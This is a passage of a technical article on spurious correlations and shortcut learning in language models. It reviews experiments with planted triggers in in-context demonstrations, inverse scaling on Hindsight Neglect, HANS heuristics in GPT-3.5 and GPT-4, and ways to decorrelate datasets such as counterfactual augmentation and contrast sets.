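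Earlier studies also found that a few conflict examples can have a large effect. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) traced the success of fine-tuned models on difficult test sets such as HANS to a small number of these examples in their training data. Lovering and colleagues report their results by the share of conflict examples, from 0.1% to 50%. But they always started from 2,000 sentences, so the number of conflict examples rose with the share, and their experiment can't show which of the two matters.

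A developer may have only one kind of conflict example. In the code example, English code might be easy to find and Spanish prose impossible. The author therefore trained on three cells of the grid, labelling the third by the weaker feature, and tested on the fourth:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | Training, label X | Test: Y if the model has learned code |
| **English** | Training, label X | Training, label Y |

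Only the code rule now fits all the training labels. Across all 663 pairs, adding the third cell moved nearly every classifier towards the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats. The classifiers then got the fourth cell right in 69% of cases, but failed systematically when the stronger feature had led by more than about 12.7 nats (odds of roughly 330,000 to 1). This is consistent with the typical shift, which can overturn a lead of 5 nats but often not one of 15.

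Most of the failures involved safety-relevant features such as lying. The third cell also had almost no effect when the competing feature was a change to the whole text, such as leetspeak. So even data that rule out the shortcut may not stop a classifier from using it. A developer who wants to detect lying is much safer using examples from all four cells than from three.

### The in-context check

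These findings may not carry over to in-context learning. Si and colleagues note that extractability, which researchers measure by training a classifier, is hard to extend to learning from a prompt. The LessWrong post reports a direct test, which placed the correlated examples in the prompt of Qwen3-1.7B. Over 32 pairs, the results had a rank correlation of about 0.63 with those from fine-tuning, but the margins were about six times smaller. At that ratio, a preference of 12 nats (odds of about 160,000 to 1) would shrink to 2 nats (about 7 to 1). According to the post, a model of this size barely does in-context classification at all.

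The correlation of 0.63 is uncertain because it comes from only 32 pairs. Fisher's transformation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.36 to 0.80, and the true range is probably wider because many of the pairs share a feature. On similar features, in-context learning resembles fine-tuning less closely than a probe does. The in-context check used an earlier list of 21 features, on which probes and fine-tuning agreed at 0.87. The author describes the in-context match as about as good as the one between probes and fine-tuning, but that comparison uses the 0.63 that probes and fine-tuning reached on a later list.

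There is also reason to think small models learn from a prompt differently. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) describes a three-cell test like the one above. A rule-based learner infers that the label depends on whether the text is code, so it labels Spanish prose Y. An exemplar-based learner compares the new text with the examples on all features. Spanish prose shares its language with the Spanish code and its form with the English prose, so this learner has no clear choice between X and Y.

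Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the test on transformers in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*. Small transformers trained on artificial data followed the rule completely when the examples were in their training data, but behaved like exemplar-based learners when the examples were in the prompt. With examples in the prompt, a language model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, a version with 7 billion was less so, and a version with 1 billion relied almost entirely on similarity. The test of the largest model used objects described by colour and shape. In a control condition where neither feature was more predictive, that model leaned towards colour, whereas Allen and colleagues found an overall preference for shape in models from 2024 and 2025.

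If Qwen3-1.7B works like that smallest model, the in-context check may measure which passages look alike to the model more than which rule it picks. Two passages in leetspeak resemble each other whatever they are about, so similarity alone could put leetspeak near the top. A third cell might then help less in a prompt than it does in training, at least for small models. Chan and colleagues also got a small transformer to follow rules in its prompt by training it on sequences that required this, so size alone doesn't determine the difference.

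## Correlations put into the examples on purpose

A model that seems to use length may instead be using the extra commas and clauses in longer texts. Researchers avoid much of this problem by adding a feature to the demonstrations, because they know what they added and can remove it. They can also select demonstrations so that a particular feature correlates with the label. Experiments of both kinds are relevant to a dispute about model size. Song and colleagues suggest that shortcuts in the prompt mislead larger models more, while Schoch and Ji found no consistent effect of size on length bias.

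### A trigger at the end of a review

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a trigger, a word or sentence unrelated to the task, to the end of every demonstration with one label and to none with the other. Suppose a prompt has two positive and two negative film reviews, and both positive ones end with "This is a shortcut." A model could then predict all four labels correctly from either the review's sentiment or the presence of that sentence. A negative review that ends with the same sentence is a conflict example, and a model that relies on the trigger will label it positive.

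The experiment covered two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. The texts were film reviews (the datasets SST-2 and MR), product reviews (CR) and social media posts that may be offensive (OLID). With ordinary prompts, OPT-13B labelled 96.03% of the SST-2 reviews correctly. On the conflict examples, its accuracy was 20.63 points lower when the trigger was a common word and 33.72 points lower, at 62.3%, when it was the sentence. Even with the sentence, the model still labelled most of these reviews by their sentiment. GPT2-large did much worse. On MR, the common word lowered its accuracy from 63.46% to 22.01%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

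A trigger might lower accuracy just by making the text odd, so Tang and colleagues also tested it in only the demonstrations and in only the test texts. With the trigger only in the demonstrations, OPT-13B's accuracy on SST-2 fell by 1.56 points for the word trigger and 3.56 for the sentence trigger. Nearly every change across all six models and the three review datasets was under 5 points. With the trigger only in the test texts, accuracy changed by less than 4 points. The large drops therefore require the trigger in both places, as one would expect if the model connects it with the label.

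These checks don't show that the model learned a rule about the trigger. It might rely on overall similarity, as Chan and colleagues' small models did, since a shared sentence makes two short reviews look alike.

Random letters, symbols, rare words and common words had broadly similar effects as triggers on SST-2. Repeating the trigger within a text strengthened its effect. Triggers lowered accuracy most at the end of the text and least at a random position. Accuracy also fell when the texts with one label were in the style of the Bible or of Shakespeare. A correlation between style and label is the most realistic of these, because all the positive examples in a prompt may well come from the same writer, whereas a trigger such as "This is a shortcut." would not be added to a review by accident.

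Choosing good demonstrations did not stop the model from using the trigger. For their main results, Tang and colleagues used the ten prompts that worked best on clean validation texts, but performance on clean texts can't show whether a prompt also teaches the model to use a trigger.

With the sentence trigger on SST-2, the drop tended to shrink as the prompt grew from two demonstrations to eight. Schoch and Ji found the opposite for length. More surprisingly, in prompts with eight demonstrations, putting the trigger in one demonstration caused a larger drop than putting it in four.

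One review containing the trigger sentence is weak evidence for a shortcut. If the other three positive reviews in the prompt lack the trigger, the rule "positive only if the trigger is there" gets three labels wrong. A more complicated rule, "go by sentiment unless the trigger is there", still fits the examples. On the Bayesian account, the demonstrations don't favour that rule over plain sentiment, and a penalty for complexity would count against it. The models followed the trigger anyway, which suggests a cruder process than comparing rules.

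Tang and colleagues also tried to detect the trigger by masking words in the prompt and measuring how much each one affected the result. On the conflict examples, the trigger word stood out. The method could help a user who has test texts containing the trigger, but a user who doesn't suspect a trigger is unlikely to have such texts.

### Did larger OPT models rely on the trigger more?

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. Their figure for SST-2 supports this, with OPT-13B losing more than the 2.7- and 6.7-billion versions. The full results are less clear. Averaged over the four datasets and both triggers, they come to:

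| Model | Accuracy on clean texts | Drop with the trigger | Accuracy on conflict examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1% | 19.2 points | 64.9% |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7% | 18.2 points | 64.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8% | 19.5 points | 67.3% |
| OPT-13B | 90.0% | 25.9 points | 64.1% |

The drop is about the same for the three smaller models and larger only for OPT-13B, so the trend within this family depends on one model. The drop does not rise steadily with size in any of the eight combinations of dataset and trigger. On MR, the drop from the trigger word was slightly larger for the smallest OPT model than for the largest (16.2 points against 15.6). On CR, the drop from the trigger sentence was 34.6 points for OPT-13B and between 49 and 59 for the others.

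OPT-13B also started from a higher clean accuracy. On the conflict examples, all four models scored between 64% and 67%, so a user who gave them texts containing the trigger would have got about the same number of wrong answers from each. The drop is still a fair measure of how many answers the trigger changed. It was 22 or 23% of clean accuracy for the smaller models and 29% for OPT-13B, a modest difference for a claim about scale.

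The gap between the two GPT-2 models is larger but less informative. With the word as trigger, GPT2-large lost 33.7 points on average and GPT2-base only 1.0. But GPT2-base scored between 50% and 53% on the clean reviews, so it could barely classify sentiment and the trigger had little to override. The sentence trigger still cut its accuracy on CR from 52.4% to 9.9%. GPT2-large is smaller than every OPT model in the test, yet with the word it lost 51.1 points on SST-2, more than any of them. Greater susceptibility in bigger models therefore can't explain the difference between the families.

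The researchers also tried a task in which the model has to copy out a piece of information, such as the name of a film's director. In the demonstrations they put a marker like "##" on both sides of the director's name, and in the test texts they put it around an actor's name. They report that larger models did worse in this task too. But for the OPT models, the average drop in accuracy over two datasets and two markers was 9.2 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 4.4 at 6.7 billion and 5.5 at 13 billion. Only the two GPT-2 models fit the claim, and GPT2-base again had much lower accuracy to begin with.

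Size makes no clear difference to the effect of triggers in OPT models up to 6.7 billion parameters, and Schoch and Ji found the same for the effect of length in OPT models of similar sizes. The result for OPT-13B could be the start of a trend in which larger models are more easily misled, but the far larger GPT-3 almost always followed sentiment over the final punctuation mark in Si and colleagues' tests. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because a punctuation mark is much less conspicuous than an out-of-place sentence.

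### Repetition as a mechanism

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, propose that language models could produce such effects without comparing rules, because they tend to repeat what is already in their context. When the sentence "Answer is A" appeared over and over in a prompt, the probability that LLaMA-7B gave to "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Repetition had this effect in every OPT and LLaMA model they tried, even with sentences made of random words.

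To find the smallest unit that produces it, they kept some tokens of a random sentence fixed and replaced all the others with new random tokens at each repetition. With two fixed tokens, say "apple" and "red", a prompt might contain "apple there is red", "apple logo was red" and "apple juice tastes red". After "apple" and some new words, "red" becomes more and more probable with each repetition. Yan and colleagues call this token co-occurrence reinforcement. Two features of it are important for shortcuts:

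- When the two tokens are next to each other, the probability of the second rises from about 0 to 0.4 within a few repetitions. When other words separate them, it rises to only about 0.2, and the number of words in between makes little difference.
- The effect is stronger in larger models. Among LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, it grew markedly with size, especially for tokens that are not adjacent.

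They attribute the behavior to training. In ordinary documents, two words that have already appeared together are more likely to appear together again, so a model has to learn this pattern to predict text well.

In a prompt with demonstrations, every token in a text can become associated with the label that follows it. In reviews labelled "positive", words like "superb" make that label more likely, but so do the sentence "This is a shortcut." and any phrase the reviews share by accident. On this view, in-context learning is the sum of many such associations, some helpful and some spurious, which can favour different next tokens.

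This mechanism explains several of the results with triggers. A sentence has more tokens than a single word, and therefore more connections to the label, and it usually caused the larger drop. Repeating the trigger also adds connections. But if distance makes little difference, the mechanism doesn't explain why a trigger works better at the end of a text than at the beginning. It also doesn't explain why one triggered demonstration would have a larger effect than four, since the reinforcement grows with every co-occurrence. That last finding may be noise.

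Yan and colleagues tested a planted correlation with MMLU, a set of exam questions with answer choices A to D. They added a polite phrase, such as "Please kindly provide your answer," to every demonstration whose correct answer was D. They then added the phrase to the test questions and checked whether the model chose D more often. With two demonstrations, accuracy on questions where D was correct was 64.1% with the phrase and 60.0% without it. On the other questions, accuracy was 62.6% with the phrase and 64.6% without it.

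They emphasise a larger gain, of 14.6 points on the D questions, but that is relative to a prompt without demonstrations, and ordinary demonstrations already raise accuracy on these questions by 7.7 points. The correlation with the phrase adds about 4 points. That is small next to the effect of "This is a shortcut." on film reviews, though the comparison is not quite fair, because if D is the correct answer a quarter of the time, a prompt with two demonstrations will often contain no example of the phrase.

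An imbalance in the labels had a larger effect. The researchers reordered the answer options so that D was correct in all five demonstrations. Accuracy on questions whose correct answer was D rose from 59.5% with balanced demonstrations to 77.2%, while accuracy on the other questions fell from 64.4% to 58.1%. The correlation here is between the word "Answer:" and the letter D, which are next to each other.

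If larger models strengthen such connections more, they should also be easier to mislead with a trigger, other things being equal. But the tests that compared reinforcement across model sizes used random words, which have no meaning that could favour a different answer. Larger models are also better at judging the sentiment of a real review, which could counteract the trigger. Researchers have tried to weaken the copying by removing neurons that copy answers from the prompt, but more capable models may resist a shortcut without this change.

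### Correct bets that teach the wrong rule

Hindsight Neglect, the contest task about bets, contains no odd words or sentences. Its ten demonstrations are misleading only because each bet's outcome matches the sign of its expected value. In one of them, David has a 30% chance of losing 5 dollars and a 70% chance of earning 250. The expected value is

$$0.7 \times 250 - 0.3 \times 5 = 173.50 \text{ dollars}.$$

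David plays and wins 250 dollars. The question is whether he made the right decision, and the answer is yes, both because the expected value is positive and because he won. In the test question, he has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of earning 5:

$$0.06 \times 5 - 0.94 \times 50 = -46.70 \text{ dollars}.$$

In one example, a man takes a terrible bet, gets lucky and wins 5 dollars, and the model is asked whether he was right to take it. The correct answer is no, because the bet was terrible, but a model that has learned "right if the person won" will answer yes. In all 315 test questions, the outcome conflicts with the quality of the bet in this way, so a score of 20% means that the model followed the outcome in 80% of cases.

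A user could easily write such a prompt by accident. When bets are this lopsided, the more likely outcome usually happens, and it usually matches the sign of the expected value. If each bet's outcome has a 90% chance of matching, all ten will match in 35% of prompts ($0.9^{10}$).

McKenzie and colleagues found that small models scored near chance, as one would expect if they can neither work out the expected value nor pick up the pattern. Scores fell below chance in models trained with more than about $10^{22}$ operations, which for models of that period corresponds to roughly 7 billion parameters. The researchers call such a decline with size inverse scaling. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) found the same decline in eight Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Larger models scored lower, and their scores fell faster during training.

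The decline doesn't continue indefinitely. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the task on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had about five times the training compute of any model in the original contest. They also tried adding an extra example, in which another conflict question follows its own ten bets and has the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

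| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| With a randomly chosen conflict example | 53.0 | 21.3 | 62.5 | 84.1 |
| With a fixed conflict example | 54.0 | 14.0 | 61.3 | 86.7 |
| With the fixed example and its reasoning | 54.9 | 56.5 | 90.8 | 97.1 |

The original prompt gives a U-shaped curve, with the 8-billion-parameter model by far the worst and the 540-billion-parameter model the best. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task like this contains a "distractor task", in this case noticing how the bet turned out. They propose that small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore the distractor and do the true task. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

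A single conflict example made a clear difference only at 62 billion parameters, where it added about 17 points. It didn't help at 8 billion, which fits the idea that this model couldn't do the true task even after the prompt had ruled out the shortcut. The small declines at 540 billion could be due to chance, given the sample of 315 questions.

Written reasoning helped far more. When the extra example explained its answer step by step and the model had to do the same for the new bet, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 14.0% to 56.5%, and the 62-billion-parameter model's rose from 61.3% to 90.8%. The demonstrations were otherwise the same. At least some of the smaller models' errors therefore came from having to answer without first writing out the calculation.

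Model size and training compute alone don't determine when performance starts to recover. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla used almost twice the training compute of PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version, yet McKenzie and colleagues report strong inverse scaling for the DeepMind models, with no sign of a recovery. They also warn that comparing model families by compute can be misleading.

GPT-4 did well on the task in results OpenAI published in 2023, though it is unclear whether that version had been trained on human feedback. A good score also doesn't prove that a model calculates expected values. In all three bets that McKenzie and colleagues print, the sign of the expected value matches the more likely outcome. A model could get them right by checking whether the person was more likely to win than to lose, a third rule that fits the labels and needs no arithmetic.

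The contest included another task with correct but misleading examples, called Repetitive Algebra. A prompt contains nine simple equations whose solution is 39, then one whose solution is 35, then a new equation whose solution is 39. A model that copies the last answer will be wrong, while one that copies the most common answer will be right without solving anything. GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models got worse with size, apparently because the larger ones copied the last answer more. PaLM improved steadily with size, from 22.0% to 90.6%, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect. Whether larger models do better or worse can therefore depend on the model family, even when the prompts are identical.

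### HANS heuristics in the demonstrations

Another test, from 2023, compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on sentence pairs from HANS. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, so the test compares them by capability rather than size.

HANS tests for three versions of a shortcut in which a model answers "entailment" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. The model may give this answer when the second sentence is made up of words from the premise (lexical overlap), is an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) or is a complete clause inside it (constituent). Each version gives the right answer for some pairs and the wrong answer for others. For example, "The professors knew that the students ran" entails "The students ran", but "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" doesn't entail "The tourists shouted".

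The researchers chose six sentence constructions from the dataset and built two kinds of prompt for each. In the first kind, the construction correlated with entailment, because eight entailed pairs with the construction were combined with eight random non-entailed pairs from SNLI. In the second kind, it correlated with non-entailment. The test set had 1,000 entailed and 1,000 non-entailed pairs, all with the construction, so half of them were conflict examples for either kind of prompt.

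If the correlation misleads a model, the model will give one label too often, and its accuracy will differ between the entailed and non-entailed pairs. The table gives this difference in percentage points, averaged over five sets of demonstrations, with a prompt without demonstrations for comparison:

| Construction | GPT-3.5: no examples | GPT-3.5: goes with entailment | GPT-3.5: goes with non-entailment | GPT-4: no examples | GPT-4: goes with entailment | GPT-4: goes with non-entailment |
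|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive voice | 1 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative clause (overlap) | 16 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative clause (subsequence) | 10 | 23 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Prepositional phrase | 16 | 11 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Clause after a verb | 81 | 86 | 30 | 84 | 66 | 98 |
| Adverb | 85 | 92 | 39 | 29 | 39 | 5 |

GPT-4 had the smaller difference in 11 of the 12 comparisons with demonstrations. Its difference was never more than 1 point for the first four constructions, so the correlation had practically no effect there. GPT-4 even became more balanced than it was without demonstrations, presumably because the examples clarified the task and the model could already classify these pairs correctly as entailed or not.

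The exception is the clause after a verb, as in "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted". When the examples paired this construction with non-entailment, GPT-4's accuracy was 51%, and its accuracy on the two labels differed by 98 points, which means it gave almost every pair the same label. GPT-3.5 scored 78% with the same kind of prompt.

But both models were already heavily biased on these pairs without any demonstrations. The published differences are absolute values, so they don't show which label each model overused, but the changes suggest an answer. In GPT-4, examples that tied the construction to entailment reduced the imbalance and examples that tied it to non-entailment increased it, as one would expect if GPT-4 had answered "entailment" too rarely from the start. GPT-3.5 shows the opposite pattern, so it probably answered "entailment" too often. The researchers suggest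 that some spurious correlations help a model recognise the features that matter, but offsetting an existing bias would produce the same improvement.

The demonstrations also had an unintended correlation between label and dataset. The pairs with the construction come from HANS, whose templates are about judges, lawyers and tourists, while the pairs with the other label come from SNLI. A model could therefore predict the label from the style of the whole pair instead of its grammar. Si and colleagues found that the source of a text came closest to sentiment in its influence on GPT-3. Drawing the pairs for both labels from HANS, with the construction under only one label, would have separated style from grammar.

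The same researchers also tested triggers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 was often easier to mislead. They used SST-2 reviews with the letters "cf" or the sentence "I watch this 3D movie" as the trigger. Unlike Tang and colleagues, they also changed labels. In one version, all 16 demonstrations were negative reviews, and the eight with the trigger were labeled "positive". GPT-4 then labeled 89% of the test reviews with "cf" and 97% of those with the sentence "positive", compared with 30% and 22% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 still classified 95% of reviews without the trigger correctly.

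In these prompts, though, only the trigger explains the labels. Labeling the 16 examples by sentiment gets eight wrong, while labeling them by the trigger gets none wrong. Following the trigger is arguably the correct response, even if the user would hate the result, and GPT-4 was better at following it.

In another version, the researchers drew 16 reviews at random, added the trigger to eight and labelled those eight "positive". If about half of the reviews are positive to begin with, the sentiment rule and the trigger rule each get about four labels wrong. The trigger worked much less well in this version. With "cf" as the trigger, GPT-4 called 11% of the triggered test reviews positive and GPT-3.5 called 17% positive. With the sentence as the trigger, the figures were 38% for GPT-4 and 9% for GPT-3.5. These figures include ordinary mistakes about sentiment.

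### Size and capability taken together

The experiments give conflicting results on the effect of model size, partly because larger models get better both at picking up patterns in the prompt, including spurious ones, and at the intended task. Which improvement matters more depends on how hard the task is and whether the intended rule still fits the demonstrations.

The Bayesian calculation for length bias, in which a shortcut becomes more probable when the model is poor at the intended task, can also produce a U-shaped curve. In the example of the ten bets, suppose the prior odds are 100 to 1 for the expected-value rule. A medium-sized model reads outcomes easily, so it gives each label a probability of 0.9 under the outcome rule, but it can't work out expected values, so it gives each label only 0.5 under the expected-value rule. After the ten demonstrations, the odds are 3.6 to 1 for the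 outcome rule.

For a large model that can work out both, the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favor of the expected value. A small model that can work out neither will perform near chance whatever the odds. The numbers are invented, but they show that increasing size could first increase and then reduce reliance on a shortcut, even if models of every size prefer the same rule at the outset. The calculation also explains why a model that can do both tasks would choose the intended one, which the distractor hypothesis leaves unexplained.

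The same reasoning fits most of the results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A correlation in the demonstrations barely affects GPT-4 on HANS pairs it can classify correctly, but on the one construction it classifies poorly on its own, its answers follow the correlation almost completely. When the labels contradict sentiment and only a trigger explains them, GPT-4 follows the trigger more than GPT-3.5 does, just as larger models followed reversed labels more than smaller ones did.

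It is harder to explain why a model follows a trigger when sentiment fits the labels equally well. OPT-13B classified 96% of clean SST-2 reviews correctly, so the demonstrations should have given it little reason to prefer the trigger, yet it lost a third of its accuracy. A tendency to copy, like the one Yan and colleagues describe, explains this better and may well grow with model size. It is unclear whether that tendency would still outweigh the judgement of a much stronger model, because the trigger experiments that left the labels correct stopped at 13 billion parameters.

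Of all these tests, only Hindsight Neglect seems to have results for models from 2025. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning can worsen the performance of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models they ran on Hindsight Neglect included Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and most scored close to perfect. Longer reasoning did little harm on the tasks from the contest.

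This doesn't necessarily mean that the newer models have a weaker tendency to follow the outcome rule. They can calculate the expected value before they answer, and step-by-step reasoning already raised the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to 90.8%. The dataset has also been public for years, so some of its questions, or discussions of the trick behind them, may be in the training data. A better test would use new bets where the more likely outcome is a loss but the expected value is positive, or the reverse.

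Longer reasoning can also create a shortcut. In another experiment, Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours correlate with grades at 0.73, and the other habits matter much less. Without examples, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours when it answered at once, but with longer reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Results for other models varied, and some showed no clear trend.

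When the prompt also contained 8 or 16 students with their grades, every model made smaller errors, and Claude Opus 4 kept focusing on study hours however long it reasoned. The models' written reasoning shows that they often looked for the students most similar to the new one and used their grades as a guide. This resembles the exemplar-based behaviour that Chan and colleagues found in much smaller models. It worked well here because the examples were a random sample of students. If all the hard-working students in the prompt had also slept badly, the same method could lead a model to expect good grades from a tired student who rarely studies.

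## Removing correlations from a dataset to test what was learned

Decorrelating a dataset means selecting, reweighting or editing its texts so that a spurious feature no longer predicts the label. This helps experimenters test which feature a model relies on. For example, if every hard-working student in a prompt also sleeps badly, they need students with only one of these habits, such as hard workers who sleep well.

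### The procedure on 200 reviews

Suppose a user has 200 labelled film reviews, half of them positive, and counts a review as long if it has more than 40 words:

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 80 | 20 |
| **Negative** | 20 | 80 |

For two yes-or-no properties, the correlation coefficient follows from the four counts and the row and column totals:

$$\frac{80 \times 80 - 20 \times 20}{\sqrt{100 \times 100 \times 100 \times 100}} = 0.6.$$

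The rule "long means positive" is right about 160 of the reviews, or 80%. These are agreeing examples, because length and sentiment give them the same label. The other 40 are conflict examples. To find out whether a model uses length, the user can take five steps:

1. List the features that might go with the label, such as length, punctuation, topic, source and author. Notes on how someone collected the texts often suggest more.
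2. Measure how strongly each feature is associated with the label.
3. Decorrelate. The simplest way is to keep 20 reviews from each cell of the table. That leaves 80 reviews, and the length rule is right about 40 of them, which is no better than guessing.
4. Train a small classifier on the spurious features alone (word count, number of commas and so on, but not the words themselves) and check that it scores near 50% on reviews it hasn't seen. This catches combinations of features that are too weak to notice one at a time.
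5. Run the language model and report its accuracy separately for agreeing and conflict examples.

The last step matters because overall accuracy on the original reviews can't tell the rules apart. Compare a pure length rule with a sentiment rule that is right 80% of the time at any length, and with a mixture that labels a random quarter of the reviews by length and the rest by sentiment:

| | Original 200 | 40 agreeing | 40 conflict | Balanced 80 |
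|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 80% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Sentiment rule | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mixture | 80% | 85% | 60% | 72.5% |

The mixture's accuracy is 25 points higher on the agreeing examples than on the conflict examples, and this gap equals the share of reviews it labels by length. In general, if a model uses length for a share $q$ of the texts and otherwise judges sentiment with accuracy $a$, it gets $q + (1-q)a$ of the agreeing examples and $(1-q)a$ of the conflict examples right, so the difference is $q$.

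The gap also has few explanations other than reliance on the correlation. Both groups have equal numbers of long and short reviews, and of positive and negative ones. A model that is less accurate on long reviews, or that predicts "positive" too often, therefore loses about as much accuracy in one group as in the other.

### How many conflict examples are enough

An accuracy of $p$ measured on $n$ texts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 40 conflict examples, this is about 8 percentage points when accuracy is near 50% and 6 points when it is near 80%. The difference in accuracy between two groups of 40 has a larger standard error, about 9 points when both accuracies are near 80%.

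With so few texts, the user would detect the mixture's 25-point gap only about three times in four. They would usually miss a smaller effect, such as the roughly 11 points of error that the correlation with length seemed to add to text-davinci-002's answers on MultiNLI. The user would need about 250 examples of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap.

The check in step 4 has the same limitation. On 80 reviews, a classifier that guesses will score 50%, give or take 5.6 points, so a score of 58% could be due to luck or a leftover correlation.

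### Selecting, weighting and pairing

Subsampling, which keeps an equal number of examples from each cell, is easy to explain but discards a lot of data. In the example it discards 120 agreeing reviews. The smallest cell determines the size of the balanced set, and cells shrink quickly as the user adds features. If exclamation marks predict the label as well as length does, and independently of it within each label, the table splits into eight cells. The smallest have 4 reviews each, so the balanced set has only 32.

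For a test set, the user doesn't have to discard anything. Reweighting keeps all 200 reviews and counts each agreeing example as 0.625 of a review and each conflict example as 2.5, so that every cell has a total weight of 50. The length rule again scores 50%. Unequal weights make the result noisier, which the effective sample size expresses:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{200^2}{160 \times 0.625^2 + 40 \times 2.5^2} = 128.$$

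The 200 weighted reviews have an effective sample size of 128, compared with 80 after subsampling. But each conflict example counts four times as much as an agreeing one, so a few wrong labels among the 40 conflict examples can distort the result. Reweighting also doesn't work for demonstrations, because examples in a prompt can't be given weights.

Both methods depend on the user's cut-off between long and short, and reviews within each of the two bins still differ in length. Suppose the lengths of positive and negative reviews follow bell curves of equal width. If 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones are above the cut-off, the average lengths are 1.68 standard deviations apart. Among the long reviews, the positive ones are still longer by 0.63 standard deviations on average. The rule "long means positive" scores 50% on the balanced set, but a classifier with the exact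 word count and a separate cut-off in each bin could score about 70%. Step 4 would miss this if its classifier were told only whether each review was long or short.

Pairing fixes the problem without using up more reviews. The user keeps all 40 conflict examples and finds each one a partner of the same length with the opposite label, so a negative review of 70 words gets a positive one of 70 words. This again gives 80 reviews with 20 in each cell, but now the positive and negative reviews match in length. The test covers a narrower range of lengths, because the longest positive reviews have no negative partners and drop out. Partners are also harder to find when texts have to match on several features at once.

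### Rewriting texts

If the data contain too few conflict examples, the user can make some. Trimming long reviews is quick but may cut the sentence that contains the verdict. Padding short reviews adds filler as a new feature. If only the short reviews are padded, filler predicts the label exactly as well as length did, because 80 of the 100 padded reviews are negative. Giving every review a short and a long version is safer because it makes length independent of the label. If a model then changes its answer between the two versions, the cause must be the length or the filler.

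In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise IMDb film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest", and 3 stars to 8. Others added sarcasm or qualifiers. The resulting dataset pairs each of 2,440 reviews with its revision.

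Any feature the workers leave unchanged occurs once under each label, even if no one has thought of it. A simple classifier trained on the original reviews learned to treat "horror" as a negative word and "romantic" as a positive one. When its training data included the revised reviews, these words no longer predicted the label.

The accuracies show how much a classifier can depend on such words. A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews got 80% right on original test reviews but 51% on revised ones. When trained on both versions, it got 83.7% on the original test reviews and 87.3% on the revised ones. BERT, a pretrained language model, was less affected. After training on originals alone, it got 87.4% on the original test reviews and 82.2% on the revised ones.

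Kaushik and colleagues also revised sentence pairs from SNLI, and their results illustrate the check in step 4. A network given only the hypothesis labelled 69% of the original pairs correctly, although the label should also depend on the premise. In the revised data, the same hypothesis appears with different premises and different labels. A hypothesis-only network trained on the revised pairs scored 34%, the same as always choosing the most common label.

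The workers spent about 5 minutes on each review and earned 65 cents per review, and the whole study cost \$10,778. At those rates, revising the 200 reviews in the example would take about 17 hours and cost \$130. If the revisions keep the lengths roughly the same, the user ends up with 400 reviews, 100 in each cell.

But revised reviews would be concentrated among the conflict examples. Revision turns a long negative review into a long positive one, so 80% of the conflict examples in the enlarged set would be revisions, compared with 20% of the agreeing examples. BERT correctly distinguished revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the two differ noticeably. If a model is less accurate on revised reviews, a gap between agreeing and conflict examples will appear that is unrelated to length. The user can avoid this by comparing agreeing and conflict examples separately within the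 originals and within the revisions.

#### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, use similar edits only for testing. They recommend that the researchers who built a dataset take texts from its test set and make small changes that usually reverse the label. A text and its edited versions form a contrast set. The researchers shouldn't consult a model while editing, because that would tailor the edits to that model's mistakes.

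The main measure is consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right. It is a strict test for shortcuts. When an edit reverses the label without changing the length, a rule that uses only length gives the same answer for both versions and gets exactly one right, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero. The 80%-accurate sentiment rule would have a consistency of 64% if its mistakes on the two versions were independent.

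On IMDb reviews, BERT classified 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the edited versions correctly, and got both versions right in 77.8% of pairs. If the 93.8% figure holds for the reviews in the contrast sets, BERT was wrong on both versions in almost no pairs. In nearly all of the remaining 22%, it must have got one version right by giving both the same answer, even though the edit had reversed the meaning. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so BERT's lower score can't be explained by the edited reviews being harder to understand.

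An edit typically took an expert 1 to 3 minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples, though some tasks took much longer. The researchers point out that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. They can show that a model has not learned the task properly, but a model that passes may still fail on an edit that nobody made.

#### Generated texts

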